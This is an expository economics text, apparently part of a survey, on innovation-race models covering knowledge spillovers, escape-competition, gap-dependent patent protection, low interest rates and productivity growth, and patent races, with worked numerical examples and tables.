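Further increases in h bring smaller gains, because firms already spend little of each round apart and the share of level industries cannot exceed 100%. Effort, however, keeps falling towards zero. The equation for level firms implies that x₀ is always less than Γ₀ / (β(r + h)), so growth can never exceed 2Γ₀ ln γ / (β(r + h)), which approaches zero as h grows. At h = 1, the industry in the example is level 96% of the time, but a lead is worth only 1.9 million, compared with 17.2 million without leaks. Neither firm tries hard to get ahead, and it takes an average of 26 years for one of them to do so. Beyond h = 1, doubling h roughly halves the growth rate.

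### The escape-competition effect

Leaks reduce effort because they shorten the time a lead lasts. Tougher competition can raise effort, as the price war in the first section did, because it can cut profit more for a firm that is level with its rival than for a leader. This escape-competition effect is a rise in Γ₀ in the equation for x₀.

Aghion and colleagues measure competition by how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for the other's. A firm level with its rival earns profits equal to half of what customers spend in the industry when they cannot substitute at all, a third at an intermediate setting, and nothing when the products are identical. When customers cannot substitute at all, better technology does not raise profits, so nobody does research and growth is zero. In their model, some competition is therefore always better for growth than none.

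The 2005 paper by Aghion and colleagues instead models competition by how much level firms collude. Level firms that collude perfectly each earn half of a leader's profit, while those that compete fully on price earn nothing. Laggards earn nothing in either case. More competition makes level firms put more effort into research, but it makes laggards put in less, because price competition reduces the profit from drawing level. The table applies this to the worked example, where a leader earns 3 million.

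| Profit of a level firm | x₀ without leaks | g/ln γ without leaks | g/ln γ at h = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million (full collusion) | 0.146 | 0.080 | 0.084 |
| 1 million | 0.172 | 0.077 | 0.094 |
| 0 (price war) | 0.217 | 0.069 | 0.102 |

Without leaks, competition lowers growth in this example even though it makes level firms try much harder. When firms compete on price, a laggard gains so little from drawing level that the industry is level only 16% of the time. When h is 0.15, the leader's knowledge brings the laggard level anyway, and competition raises growth, so the catch-up rate can determine whether competition's effect on growth is positive or negative. The 2005 paper proves that where growth first rises and then falls with competition, a higher h moves the peak to a higher level of competition. In both papers, competition and leaks affect each other, so a government that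 sets patent and competition rules separately may get either wrong.

The 2005 paper also tests the model on 311 companies listed in London, across 17 British industries, between 1973 and 1994. It measures innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them, and competition by how small profit margins are. Patenting first rises and then falls with competition, and the pattern holds when the estimates rely on changes in competition that came from outside the industry, such as privatisations. As the model predicts, productivity gaps between firms are wider in more competitive industries. Where gaps are smaller than the median, firms patent more at any given level of competition. These results are decent support for the idea that close rivals innovate to get away from each other. They are weaker evidence about h, because the study measures the gaps between firms, which can be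 small for many reasons, and not how much knowledge leaks between them.

### The idle leader

All of this depends on the leader doing no research, and the two papers justify that differently. Aghion and colleagues present the one-step race as an approximation for very large innovations. A firm whose costs are a tiny fraction of its rival's already earns nearly the maximum profit, so another step would add almost nothing. But their calibration to the American economy uses a step size of 1.135, which puts the leader's costs only 12% below the laggard's. At that gap, another step would still raise the leader's profit a lot.

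In the 2005 paper, the leader stops doing research because, if it moved ahead again, the laggard would automatically learn its previous technology and stay one step behind. The leader would gain nothing from the research. Chen and Ming make the same assumption at their maximum gap. So even with h = 0, the model contains a strong knowledge spillover, but it never appears in the equations because it deters the leader from doing the research that would trigger it.

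Limiting the lead to one step makes a higher catch-up rate look better for growth than it would if leaders kept innovating. In the worked example without leaks, no one works on anything new 78% of the time, and leaks raise growth mostly by reducing that time. As a rough check, suppose that leaders added 0.05 new technologies a year while they were ahead and everyone else's effort stayed as in the table. Then g/ln γ would be 0.116 without leaks, 0.120 at h = 0.05 and 0.117 at h = 0.15. Growth would peak at a lower catch-up rate, and the gain at h = 0.15 would shrink from 22% to less than 2%. Even this overstates the gain, since a leader's own effort would probably fall as its lead became easier to copy. With longer ladders, Aghion and colleagues do find cases in which growth falls with h from the start.

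## Effort when the lead can grow

When a lead can grow beyond one step, the leader also has something to gain from research. Write Vₙ for the value of leading by n steps and V₋ₙ for the value of being n steps behind. The leader's value equation becomes

rVₙ = πₙ − βxₙ²/2 + xₙ(Vₙ₊₁ − Vₙ) − (x₋ₙ + h)(Vₙ − V₀)

The leader's own success adds one step to its lead. A success by the laggard, or a leak, wipes out the whole lead, because catch-up here is quick. The effort rules are

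- leader: xₙ = (Vₙ₊₁ − Vₙ)/β
- laggard: x₋ₙ = (V₀ − V₋ₙ)/β

These equations have no simple solution, since the value at each gap depends on the value at the next, so Aghion and colleagues solved them numerically. They capped the lead at some number of steps, then raised the cap until industries almost never came near it. They set the interest rate at 3%, the step size at 1.135, β at 0.8 and customers' spending in each industry at 1. Without leaks, and averaged over all degrees of competition, the model economy grows by 2% a year and spends 2.5% of its output on research, roughly like the post-war United States.

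### Why leaders slow down

Each further step adds less profit than the one before. If customers see the two products as identical, a leader n steps ahead keeps a share 1 − 1.135⁻ⁿ of what they spend as profit. The first step earns it 11.9% of the industry's sales, the sixth adds 6.3 percentage points, the eleventh adds 3.4 and the twenty-first adds 0.9. A firm's value therefore rises steeply when the firms are nearly level and flattens out as the lead grows. A leader's effort is proportional to the value it would gain from one more step, so level firms work hardest and leaders do less the further ahead they are. Acemoglu and Akcigit prove the same ranking for identical products and a catch-up rate that is the same at every gap.

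When firms sell identical products, a laggard earns nothing however far behind it is. It therefore gains the same amount from drawing level at every gap, and its effort is the same too. When products differ, a laggard still makes some sales, but fewer with each step it falls behind. It gains more from drawing level the further behind it is, so it works harder. Aghion and colleagues find that when products differ and steps are very small, a laggard's effort is proportional to the gap, so a firm ten steps behind aims for ten times the success rate of a firm one step behind.

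A higher h flattens the value curve, so every firm's effort falls. It also means that industries spend more time level. In most of the cases that Aghion and colleagues computed, this extra time level outweighs the lower effort at first, so growth rises and then falls as h increases, as in the one-step race.

The exception arises when competition is close to perfect and innovation steps are not very large. Growth then falls as h rises, starting from h = 0. A likely reason is that, when products are nearly identical, a leader's profit keeps rising over many steps, so leaders keep innovating and an industry with a wide gap still advances. Closing that gap therefore adds less to growth, while spillovers reduce the research effort of every leader, whatever the size of its lead.

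Aghion and colleagues find that when a government can choose both the catch-up rate h and the degree of competition, growth is always fastest under the strongest possible competition. Unless steps are large, the best h is then zero. Spillovers therefore help growth mainly where competition is weaker than it could be.

### When distance buys safety

Under quick catch-up, a lead of twenty steps is no safer than a lead of one, because a single success by the laggard erases either. This removes the discouragement effect, important in other race models, in which a laggard's effort falls as the lead it must overcome grows.

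In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) showed that when two competitors' progress depends partly on chance, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, asked whether the gap tends to grow or shrink. Several forces affect this, but one general tendency is for the race to move towards whichever position gives the two firms the higher joint payoff.

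Suppose a leader earns 10 million a year and a laggard nothing, while two level firms earn 3 million each. A tie would cost the leader 7 million a year and bring the laggard only 3 million, so the leader has more reason to prevent the tie than the laggard has to achieve it. The leader can postpone the tie by extending its lead if laggards catch up one step at a time, but not if a single success closes any gap.

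*Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (Steinmetz, 2008) finds that when the laggard must catch up one step at a time and gains nothing from the leader's knowledge, its effort falls as the gap widens. The leader's effort rises, because each step lengthens the time it can expect to stay ahead. But when the interest rate is positive, both efforts eventually fall to zero. The leader has the same motive in the slow catch-up version of Acemoglu and Akcigit's model. With patents that last fifty years on average, a leader one step ahead succeeds 1.10 times a year, compared with 0.99 for a firm level with its rival, so level firms no longer work hardest.

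Aghion and colleagues consider a version between these cases, in which the laggard's catch-up rate falls as the gap widens. Leaders and level firms do more research than in the main model, because each step also makes the leader harder to catch. Laggards do less, because their research is less productive. Industries are level less often, so spillovers have more room to raise growth by bringing firms closer together. Because level industries are rarer, tougher competition, which makes them rarer still, also reduces growth in more cases.

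The profit figures above may explain why, in Aghion and colleagues' version where leaders can shelve inventions, no firm shelves one that puts it just one step ahead. A firm that held back its first step would earn only what it earns when level with its rival. Holding back the twenty-first step costs the leader less than 1% of industry sales and keeps in reserve an invention that the laggard cannot copy. Shelving makes sense only if rivals learn from the product itself, because a hidden invention would still leak if they learned by hiring the leader's engineers.

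### When diffusion speeds up a dominant firm

In all these races, leaks lower the leader's effort at any given gap. Mookherjee and Ray (1991), in *On the Competitive Pressure Created by the Diffusion of Innovations*, describe a market where leaks can still make a leader innovate sooner. One dominant firm faces many small rivals that cannot innovate. The dominant firm has a fixed list of cost-cutting innovations, each with a one-off cost, and chooses when to adopt them. As the rivals copy these innovations, their cost approaches the dominant firm's at a rate proportional to the difference, as in the diffusion rule of Nelson and Phelps. The constant of proportionality, h here, is λ in Mookherjee and Ray's notation.

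If the firms compete on price, the dominant firm sells just below its rivals' cost and takes the whole market. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at price p, and an innovation would cut the dominant firm's unit cost from 40 to 35. When rivals' cost is 60, the firm sells 40 units and the innovation saves it 200 a year. Once rivals' cost has fallen to 50, the firm has to charge less and sells 50 units, so the same innovation saves 250. Because the innovation becomes more valuable as rivals' cost falls, the firm waits until that cost reaches a threshold, innovates, and then waits again.

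Faster diffusion lowers rivals' cost more quickly, which brings the next innovation forward. But it also erodes the new advantage more quickly, so rivals' cost must fall further before the firm finds the innovation worth paying for. Mookherjee and Ray prove that the first innovation comes very late both when the diffusion rate h is close to zero and when it is just below the rate at which the firm would give up on innovating. The first innovation comes earliest at some rate in between.

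A higher h can make the firm adopt innovations sooner, but it never increases the number that the firm eventually adopts. The result also depends on price competition. If the firms choose quantities instead, rivals with lower costs produce more and the dominant firm sells less. In the example, the innovation would be worth 189 when rivals' cost is 60 and 167 when it is 50. Under quantity competition, the firm adopts each innovation at once or never, and faster diffusion can only reduce the number it adopts. Mookherjee and Ray add that the result under price competition might also fail if customers did not see the products as identical.

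### Protecting large leads more than small ones

Acemoglu and Akcigit, who set a separate catch-up rate for each size of lead (h₁, h₂ and so on), found that a government should want knowledge to leak slowest from large leads. Aghion and colleagues had conjectured something like the opposite, that large leads should leak fastest if leaders far ahead do little research and level firms do a lot.

A small invented example shows why. The lead can be one or two steps. It earns 6 million a year at one step and 10 million at two. The interest rate is 5% and β is 100 million. To keep the arithmetic short, being level is worth nothing and laggards catch up only through leaks. A two-step leader does no research, so V₂ = 10/(0.05 + h₂). The value of a one-step lead solves

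(0.05 + h₁)V₁ = 6 + (V₂ − V₁)²/200

where the last term is the surplus from working towards the second step. It drops out if the second step is worth less than the first.

| Protection | h₁ | h₂ | V₁ (millions) | V₂ (millions) | Effort when level | Effort one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak for all leads | 0.15 | 0.15 | 35 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Strong for large leads only | 0.15 | 0.05 | 63 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
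| Strong for all leads | 0.05 | 0.05 | 80 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Strong for small leads only | 0.05 | 0.15 | 60 | 50 | 0.60 | 0 |

If protection is weak everywhere and is then strengthened only for two-step leads, the value of a two-step lead doubles. A one-step leader then has more to gain from another success and raises its effort from 0.15 to 0.37. A one-step lead is also worth more, even though its own protection has not changed, because it can become a two-step lead. Level firms therefore try harder too. Better protection for large leads raises effort among firms that hope to reach one, which Acemoglu and Akcigit call the trickle-down effect.

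When only large leads get strong protection, level firms put less effort into research and one-step leaders put in more than when all leads get it, because staying one step ahead is risky. When only small leads get strong protection, one-step leaders stop doing research altogether, because another success would end their protection.

### How much gap-dependent protection could add

In Acemoglu and Akcigit's full model, the two firms compete on price with identical products and each step raises productivity by 5%. Firms hire researchers from the same workforce that makes the goods. The government chooses separate catch-up rates for leads of one to four steps, and a single rate for leads of five or more. If the government has to choose one rate for every lead, the best choice is zero, which means patents that never expire. If it can vary the rate, it does better:

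| | Full protection | Best gap-dependent protection |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up rate, one-step lead (h₁) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Catch-up rate, two-step lead (h₂) | 0 | 0.08 |
| Catch-up rate, larger leads | 0 | 0 |
| Effort when level | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Effort one step ahead | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Effort one step behind | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Share of industries level | 24% | 46% |
| Share of workers in research | 3.2% | 2.8% |
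| Growth per year | 1.86% | 2.04% |

Protection lasts only 1.4 years on average for a one-step lead, about twelve years for a two-step lead, and forever for a larger lead. One-step leaders work harder, as in the small example, and growth rises even though fewer people do research.

The extra growth comes from level industries, not directly from those leaders. By the rounded figures in the table, level industries produce 0.17 new technologies per industry per year under full protection and 0.23 under the best policy, because there are almost twice as many of them. Industries with a one-step leader produce slightly fewer, 0.08 instead of 0.10, because there are fewer such industries. The trickle-down effect lets the government bring more firms level without the collapse in leaders' research that a uniform leak would cause.

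The welfare gain is harder to accept. Acemoglu and Akcigit measure welfare by an index that combines initial consumption with growth, and it rises from 683.0 to 692.1. Faster growth accounts for only 0.7 of those 9.1 points. The rest comes from a 52% increase in initial consumption, which cannot be right. In the model, the firm with the best technology already makes all of each industry's output and 97% of workers are in production, so output could rise by only a few per cent with the same technology. The growth gain alone is equivalent to a permanent increase in consumption of about 3.7%, still a large effect for a change in patent rules.

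The best gap-dependent policy also gives the smallest leads the least protection in other versions of the model. With slow catch-up, a uniform fifty-year patent gives growth of 2.5%. The best uniform policy shortens protection to nine years and lowers growth to 2.3%, and the best gap-dependent policy brings it back to 2.5%. The case for weaker protection under slow catch-up is much less convincing because it depends on another implausible jump in consumption, this time 19-fold.

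The gain in growth is larger if laggards can also build directly on the leader's technology and overtake it, with a 10% risk of having to pay the leader for patent infringement. Growth is 2.6% with the best uniform payment and 3.1% with a payment that starts at zero for one-step leads and increases with the gap.

The argument for protecting large leads assumes that research continues once a firm has one. Piazza and Zheng (2019), in *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail*, question this. In their model, a laggard one step behind can overtake the leader for what it would cost the leader to advance, but a laggard two steps behind finds research too expensive and stops. The leader, no longer at risk of being overtaken, stops too. A one-step leader may therefore work hard for a while, but research ends once its lead reaches two steps.

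The model economy can settle into fast growth, where only laggards innovate, or slow growth, where leaders also innovate and many industries end up with no research. In the slow-growth outcome, growth is proportional to τ, the rate at which a two-step lead shrinks back to one step. This rate corresponds to h₂, so halving h₂ would halve growth. The best treatment of large leads therefore depends on whether laggards that are far behind keep trying to innovate.

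### What leaders spend in practice

Piazza and Zheng also examined the accounts of listed American firms from 1962 to 2018. They defined an industry's leader each year as the firm with the largest market share, and followed firms that led one of the ten most research-intensive industries at some point. They used market share and years of leadership as proxies for the size of the lead, and compared each firm with itself over time.

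Research spending first rises and then falls with both market share and years of leadership. The estimated curves peak at a market share of about 66% and after about 21 years of leadership. Spending is about 15% below its peak at a share of 80%, and about 26% below after 40 years.

The rising part of these curves is weak evidence about effort, because a firm that gains market share usually grows, and larger firms spend more on everything. The falling part is harder to explain by size. It fits both the prediction that leaders slow down as another step adds less profit and Piazza and Zheng's account, in which leaders stop once their rivals have given up. Market share is also a rough measure of a technology gap, since a firm can hold a large share because of its brand or distribution network.

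None of this evidence tests the trickle-down effect, which would require comparing leaders whose large leads are protected to different degrees. The closest thing to such a comparison comes from the antitrust case that the US Department of Justice brought against Microsoft in May 1998. Acemoglu and Akcigit plot research spending relative to the industry average for Microsoft and for a group of ten other large software companies. Both had been rising since the 1980s, and both appear to decline after the case began.

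A decline at Microsoft is unsurprising. A decline at the other companies fits the trickle-down effect, since they had less reason to become dominant if dominance might bring a lawsuit. But Acemoglu and Akcigit acknowledge that smaller firms may have increased their research, which would also lower the others' spending relative to the average. The dot-com crash also followed within two years, so this single case can't separate the lawsuit's effect from that of other events in the software industry at the time.

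## Sudden and gradual catch-up

In the one-step race, level firms do more research when the interest rate falls, just as they do when the catch-up rate falls. Real interest rates in advanced economies fell by about 4.5 percentage points between 1985 and 2015, so research should have boomed. Instead, productivity growth slowed in the 2000s, while leading firms pulled further ahead. Liu, Mian and Sufi (2022), in *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth*, argue that low interest rates may have helped cause the slowdown. Their argument requires slow catch-up, in which laggards close the gap one step at a time. López-Salido and colleagues let some laggards close the whole gap at once and reach the opposite conclusion.

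### A race for a permanent lead

The simplest version of Liu and colleagues' argument is a race that ends when one firm gets two steps ahead. A leader earns 1 a year whether it is one or two steps ahead, level firms earn ½ each, and a laggard earns nothing. Research costs x²/2 and no knowledge leaks, so h is zero. A two-step lead lasts forever and is worth V₂ = 1/r, while a firm two steps behind is worth nothing. The other three values satisfy

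- One step ahead: rV₁ = 1 − x₁²/2 + x₁(V₂ − V₁) − x₋₁(V₁ − V₀)
- Level: rV₀ = ½ − x₀²/2 + x₀(V₁ − V₀) − x₀(V₀ − V₋₁)
- One step behind: rV₋₁ = −x₋₁²/2 + x₋₁(V₀ − V₋₁) − x₁V₋₁

The leader's second step makes its position safer but brings no extra profit. The value of that safety depends on the interest rate. The table shows solutions to the equations for a leader that earns 1 million a year and a research cost of β = 100 million, with values in millions.

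| Interest rate | V₂ | V₁ | V₀ | V₋₁ | Leader's effort (x₁) | Level effort (x₀) | Laggard's effort (x₋₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.037 |
| 5% | 20 | 14.6 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 0.054 | 0.074 | 0.056 |
| 2% | 50 | 32.0 | 13.4 | 2.8 | 0.180 | 0.187 | 0.106 |
| 1% | 100 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 5.0 | 0.375 | 0.379 | 0.196 |

At 10%, the laggard does more than twice as much research as the leader, because catching up would bring it half a million a year and the leader already has its full profit. At 1%, the leader does almost twice as much research as the laggard. A permanent lead is then worth 100 million, and two level firms compete so hard for it that each spends 7.2 million a year on research while earning half a million. Together the two firms are worth only 49 million, less than half the value of a permanent lead.

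A laggard that catches up enters a costly contest with the leader, a position worth only 19.6 million more than being behind. The leader would lose 37.9 million if the laggard caught up and would gain 37.5 million by securing a permanent lead. The prospect of this contest therefore discourages the laggard and motivates the leader.

Liu and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that a fall in the interest rate always raises the leader's effort by more than the laggard's, and that the difference grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. The reason is easiest to see after putting the effort rules into the first two equations, with β back at 1:

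- rV₁ = 1 + x₁²/2 − x₀x₋₁
- rV₀ = ½ + x₀²/2 − x₀x₋₁

The left sides cannot exceed 1, because no position is worth more than 1/r. But the efforts become very large as r approaches zero, so x₁²/2 and x₀²/2 must both come close to x₀x₋₁. Level firms and leaders therefore both make about twice as much effort as laggards.

This imbalance can persist even when catch-up is sometimes sudden. In the paper's online appendix, *Supplement to “Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth”* (2022), Liu and colleagues let a successful laggard jump straight to a permanent lead with some probability. The leader still tries harder than the laggard unless the jump is certain. Solving their equation for the ratio of the leader's effort to the laggard's gives 2 when jumps never happen, 1.45 when a quarter of the laggard's successes are jumps and 1.19 when half are. Without jumps, the leader tries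 harder as long as its research costs less than four times as much as the laggard's.

But every firm in the table does more research as the interest rate falls, so the example shows why leaders respond more strongly than laggards, but it doesn't explain why growth would slow.

### When laggards give up

In Liu and colleagues' full model, the lead can grow without limit and is never safe. A laggard n steps behind moves up one step at the rate x₋ₙ + h, where h is a constant that they write as κ. To solve the model algebraically, they assume that the cost of research is proportional to effort, up to a maximum effort X. Each firm then either works at full effort or does no research.

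In equilibrium, laggards work until the gap exceeds some number of steps, and leaders keep working at least as long. While both firms work, the gap tends to shrink, because the laggard advances at X + h and the leader at X. Once the laggard stops working, it advances only at h, and the gap tends to widen until the leader stops too.

A laggard gives up because it would have to close the gap one step at a time, with both firms spending heavily throughout, before it had a chance to lead. The leader keeps doing research for a while because spillovers might otherwise return it to that costly competition. Each extra step ahead makes this less likely, and the leader stops when another step would reduce the risk too little to justify the cost.

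The extra work that leaders do to build this buffer can reduce growth. Suppose X is 1 a year, h is 0.25 and laggards give up once they are more than three steps behind. If leaders also stop working once their lead exceeds three steps, the average industry produces 0.66 new technologies a year. If leaders keep working until their lead exceeds five steps, the figure falls to 0.29. In that case, the laggard has given up in 95% of industries, and most leaders have stopped working until a leak shortens their lead.

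These figures come from Liu and colleagues' formula for growth. In the long run, laggards' technology must improve as fast as leaders', or the average gap would keep changing, so growth can be measured from the laggards' side alone. If a share s of industries have a laggard that is still working and a share q have one that has given up, then

g = [s(X + h) + qh] ln γ

where γ is again the size of a step. Level industries have no laggard, so they add nothing to this sum.

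A lower interest rate makes both firms willing to work at larger gaps, but it extends the leader's range faster than the laggard's. Liu and colleagues prove that as the interest rate approaches zero, the share of industries whose laggard has given up approaches 100%. Growth then approaches

g = h ln γ

This is also the lowest growth possible in the model as long as laggards do any research. Growth therefore follows an inverted U as the interest rate falls from a high level, first rising and eventually falling back towards this minimum.

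Leaks usually reduce the leader's effort, but near this floor they are its only reason to innovate, and it innovates just enough to replace the lead it loses. Doubling the catch-up rate h would double growth, much as in Piazza and Zheng's slow-growth outcome. Neither the leader's profit nor the cost of research appears in the formula.

Liu and colleagues also solve the model numerically with quadratic research costs and find the same floor. They chose h = 0.0393 a year and γ = 1.21, which put the floor at 0.75% growth a year. In their calibration, growth is 1.1% at the real interest rate of 1984–2000 (4.69%) and 0.76% at that of 2001–2016 (1.09%), so the American economy had almost reached the floor in the later period. They set four parameters to match four numbers, growth and the profit share in each period, so the close match with actual growth does not test the theory.

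### What would raise growth at very low rates

The formula also implies which policies would raise the floor. Liu and colleagues compared a 10% tax on leaders' profits, a 10% cut in laggards' research costs and a 10% increase in h. The tax and the cost cut leave the floor unchanged, because a permanent lead becomes so valuable at very low interest rates that leaders still invest as much as needed to discourage their rivals. The tax also reduces growth at higher interest rates. Raising h by 10% lifts the floor from 0.75% to 0.82%, and it also increases growth when growth is already well above the floor.

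If the catch-up rate depends on the gap, only its value at very large gaps affects the growth floor. Helping laggards up to five or ten steps behind raises growth at ordinary interest rates, but the benefit fades as the interest rate approaches zero. This conflicts with Acemoglu and Akcigit's best policy, which allows no knowledge spillovers from leaders more than two steps ahead. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, that policy would reduce the floor to zero.

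Part of the disagreement is about whether a leak closes the whole gap. Catch-up is quick in Acemoglu and Akcigit's main model, so a laggard never has to fight its way back step by step. Even in their slow catch-up version, research moves a laggard up one step but an expired patent still closes the whole gap. López-Salido and colleagues computed that growth rises steadily in both versions as the discount rate falls. (The discount rate measures how much less households value future consumption, and a fall in it lowers interest rates.)

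### A small chance of closing the whole gap

Liu and colleagues accept that their result depends on slow catch-up. They write that lower interest rates would always raise investment if laggards could always leapfrog leaders. They defend the assumption by pointing out that without it, firms such as Amazon or Google could lose their lead overnight with no chance to respond. They also argue that it explains why leading firms do defensive research, put up barriers to entry and buy young rivals.

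The result can fail even when most catch-up is still slow. López-Salido and colleagues modified Liu and colleagues' calibrated model to give each successful laggard a 5% chance of closing the whole gap, and the inverted U practically disappeared. With a 25% chance, growth rose sharply as the discount rate approached zero.

This small chance of sudden catch-up matters because it means the laggard needs at most about twenty successes on average to draw level, however large the gap. A patient firm may find that many successes worth funding, in which case the leader has to keep doing research too.

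This is compatible with the appendix result that leaders do more research than laggards even when some successes are jumps, because growth falls to the floor only if laggards stop research altogether.

López-Salido and colleagues inferred their own estimate of this chance, φ = 28%, from a model rather than from observed cases of firms catching up. They simulated 50,000 industries for twelve years and chose φ, the size of a step and the productivity of research to match about a dozen facts, including productivity growth, price markups over cost, the volatility of profits and research spending relative to sales. Markups are especially informative about φ because a leader that rivals rarely catch builds up a large cost advantage and charges a higher markup. In the data, 12% of industries have an average markup above 40%, compared with 11% in the estimated model. Lowering φ to 5% would raise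 the model's figure to 83%.

The estimate is more robust than one might expect from an indirect method. It ranged from 16% to 82% when López-Salido and colleagues changed other assumptions, including by tripling the average markup, and growth rose in every case as the discount rate fell. However, profits also fluctuate with demand and input prices. The model omits these causes, so it may count some of the resulting fluctuations as sudden catch-up.

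When López-Salido and colleagues added new firms to the model and used data from 2004 onwards, their estimate of φ for established laggards was much lower, at 7%. Low interest rates still raised growth in this version because new firms had a high chance of catching up quickly, about 48% over the full period. For recent years, the case against Liu and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends more on new firms than on established laggards.

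Both models could also be wrong about how distance affects a laggard's chance of closing the gap. In López-Salido and colleagues' main model, a firm fifty steps behind has the same chance as a firm five steps behind. Liu and colleagues conjecture that their result would still hold if that chance shrank to zero as the gap grew. An overall average of φ cannot settle this, because the dispute is about laggards so far behind that they might give up.

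### How a lower discount rate changes growth

In the estimated model, a fall of one percentage point in the discount rate raises growth by 0.10 percentage points a year. López-Salido and colleagues split this change into three parts:

- **Direct effect, +0.15.** Future profits are worth more today, so leaders and level firms would do more research even if their rivals' efforts stayed the same.
- **Strategic effect, −0.06.** Firms also respond to each other. Harder work by laggards far behind makes large leads less secure, which weakens the trickle-down effect on leaders with smaller leads.
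- **Composition effect, +0.01.** Harder work by laggards keeps firms slightly closer together, and firms with close rivals do more research.

The strategic effect has the sign that Liu and colleagues' theory predicts, but it is less than half the size of the direct effect. When catch-up is slow and rates are very low, the composition effect turns negative, because laggards give up and the gap between them and the leaders widens. The strategic and composition effects together then outweigh the direct effect.

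### Patents and credit

Whether quick catch-up is possible also reverses the effects of other policies. López-Salido and colleagues compared their estimated model with a version of Liu and colleagues' model:

| | Slow catch-up only | 28% chance of quick catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting an already low discount rate | Lowers growth | Raises growth |
| Weakening patents somewhat | Raises growth | Lowers growth |
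| Best response of patent policy when the discount rate falls | Weaker patents, at very low rates | Stronger patents |
| Making it harder to borrow for research | Can raise growth at low rates | Lowers growth |

Weaker patents normally lower markups, so firms produce more with the technology they have, but they also reduce the reward for research. When all catch-up is slow, this trade-off disappears at the patent length in Liu and colleagues' calibration. Faster expiry forces leaders to work to keep their lead and brings laggards close enough to keep trying, so growth rises while markups fall. López-Salido and colleagues call this a "free lunch". The best expiry rate raises growth by 0.11 percentage points a year and gives households a total gain equivalent to 8.5% more consumption. If patents expire very quickly, the usual trade-off returns.

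In the estimated model with a discount rate of 2%, patents should never expire. Letting them expire at a rate of 5% a year would reduce household welfare by the equivalent of 4.5% of consumption. The two versions of the model therefore imply opposite changes to h. To act on either result, a government would first need to know how often laggards close large gaps at once.

Borrowing limits work in a similar way. They mostly restrict firms with small leads, which want to spend a lot on research but have less future profit to borrow against than dominant firms. When catch-up is quick, the limits slow some of the most innovative firms. If laggards can only catch up slowly, the limits also stop these firms from building the long leads that make laggards give up.

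### The dispute over timing

Liu and colleagues also simulated a sudden fall in the real interest rate from 4% to 2%. Growth rose at first, because firms responded at once while the gaps between leaders and laggards took time to widen. In the published paper, the boom lasted 0.75 quarters, and growth then fell from its original 1.1% towards 0.82%.

Chikis, Goldberg and López-Salido (2023), in *A Comment on: “Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth”*, found that the boom should have lasted about 20 years. Liu and colleagues had entered annual rates in percent, so a catch-up rate of 0.0393 a year became 3.93 and everything in the simulation happened a hundred times too fast. They had also calculated growth with a formula that holds only after the share of industries at each gap has settled, which left out the effect of changes in those shares. With both corrections, the boom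 is large as well as long, and the gap between leaders and laggards widens much more slowly. Chikis and colleagues also point out a problem with the calculation of profit shares, but add that none of these problems affects Liu and colleagues' main theoretical results.

Liu, Mian and Sufi accept the correction in *Response to Chikis, Goldberg, and Lopez-Salido (2023)*. They explain that a cut from 4% to 2% is a poor experiment because it moves from the side of the inverted U where lower rates raise growth to the side where they reduce it. They instead cut the interest rate net of growth by 0.06 percentage points, a typical quarterly change. The cut raises growth permanently when this rate starts at 3.59%, its 1984–2000 level. When it starts at 0.33%, its 2001–2016 level, growth rises for 1.4 quarters and then falls below its initial rate.

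The new exercise supports the theory's prediction about the direction of the effect, but the effect is tiny at low rates. Growth changes by only about a thousandth of a percentage point, partly because it is already at 0.76% and can't fall much further before reaching the floor of 0.75%.

The longer boom is a more serious problem for the historical argument. Liu and colleagues' calibration treats 1984–2000 and 2001–2016 as two periods in which the economy had fully adjusted to its interest rate. If a large fall in rates can bring two decades of faster growth before the slowdown, the economy would not have had time to adjust within either period. Low rates could still explain the slow growth after 2000 if most of the adjustment happened earlier, but neither simulation follows the actual path of interest rates since the 1980s.

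## Races that end when someone wins a prize

In most of the races described so far, a successful firm gains a better position that it can later lose. A patent race ends when the first firm reaches the goal and takes the prize. The catch-up rate h describes knowledge that leaks while the firms are still racing, which changes who is likely to win. The loser can also copy the finished invention afterwards, which changes how much winning is worth.

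### Races without a memory

In the early models of Loury (1979) and of Lee and Wilde (1980), a firm's chance of making the discovery depends only on what it is doing now, not on its past research. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) point out that these models hardly describe a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. Without a laggard, the models also cannot include a catch-up rate.

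Suppose that two firms compete for a prize of 1, which could stand for a billion dollars. The loser gets nothing, research costs x²/2 a year and the interest rate is 10%. If D is the value of being in this race, the effort rule gives x = 1 − D, and the value equation is

0.1D = −x²/2 + x(1 − D) − xD

The solution is x = 0.696 and D = 0.304, so one firm makes the discovery after 0.7 years on average. A firm with no rival would choose x = 0.358 and take 2.8 years on average. If the two firms agreed to maximise their joint profit, each would choose x = 0.270, and its position would be worth 0.365. Competing firms choose a higher x because each ignores the loss its success causes the other.

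In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) models firms that build up knowledge over time and can adjust their effort to everyone's stock of it. Their effort rises as a final deadline approaches, but it does not depend on how much any firm has learned. This is because she assumes that each extra unit of knowledge is equally likely to bring success, so having a lot of it is no advantage.

### When a small lead decides the race

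Fudenberg and colleagues' first model is at the other extreme. A firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on research, and the firm can only continue at a fixed cost or quit for good. One firm could make a profit alone, but two firms that both stayed until the end would lose money. The firm that started first then faces no competition, even if it started only a day earlier.

To see why, suppose both firms carry on. At some point the early starter has enough experience to expect a profit even if its rival never quits. The late starter, a day behind, still expects a loss, so it would have to quit. Since it knows this in advance, it has no reason to pay for research in the meantime and quits at once. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead. It can happen even if the late starter would have had almost as good a chance of making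 the discovery.

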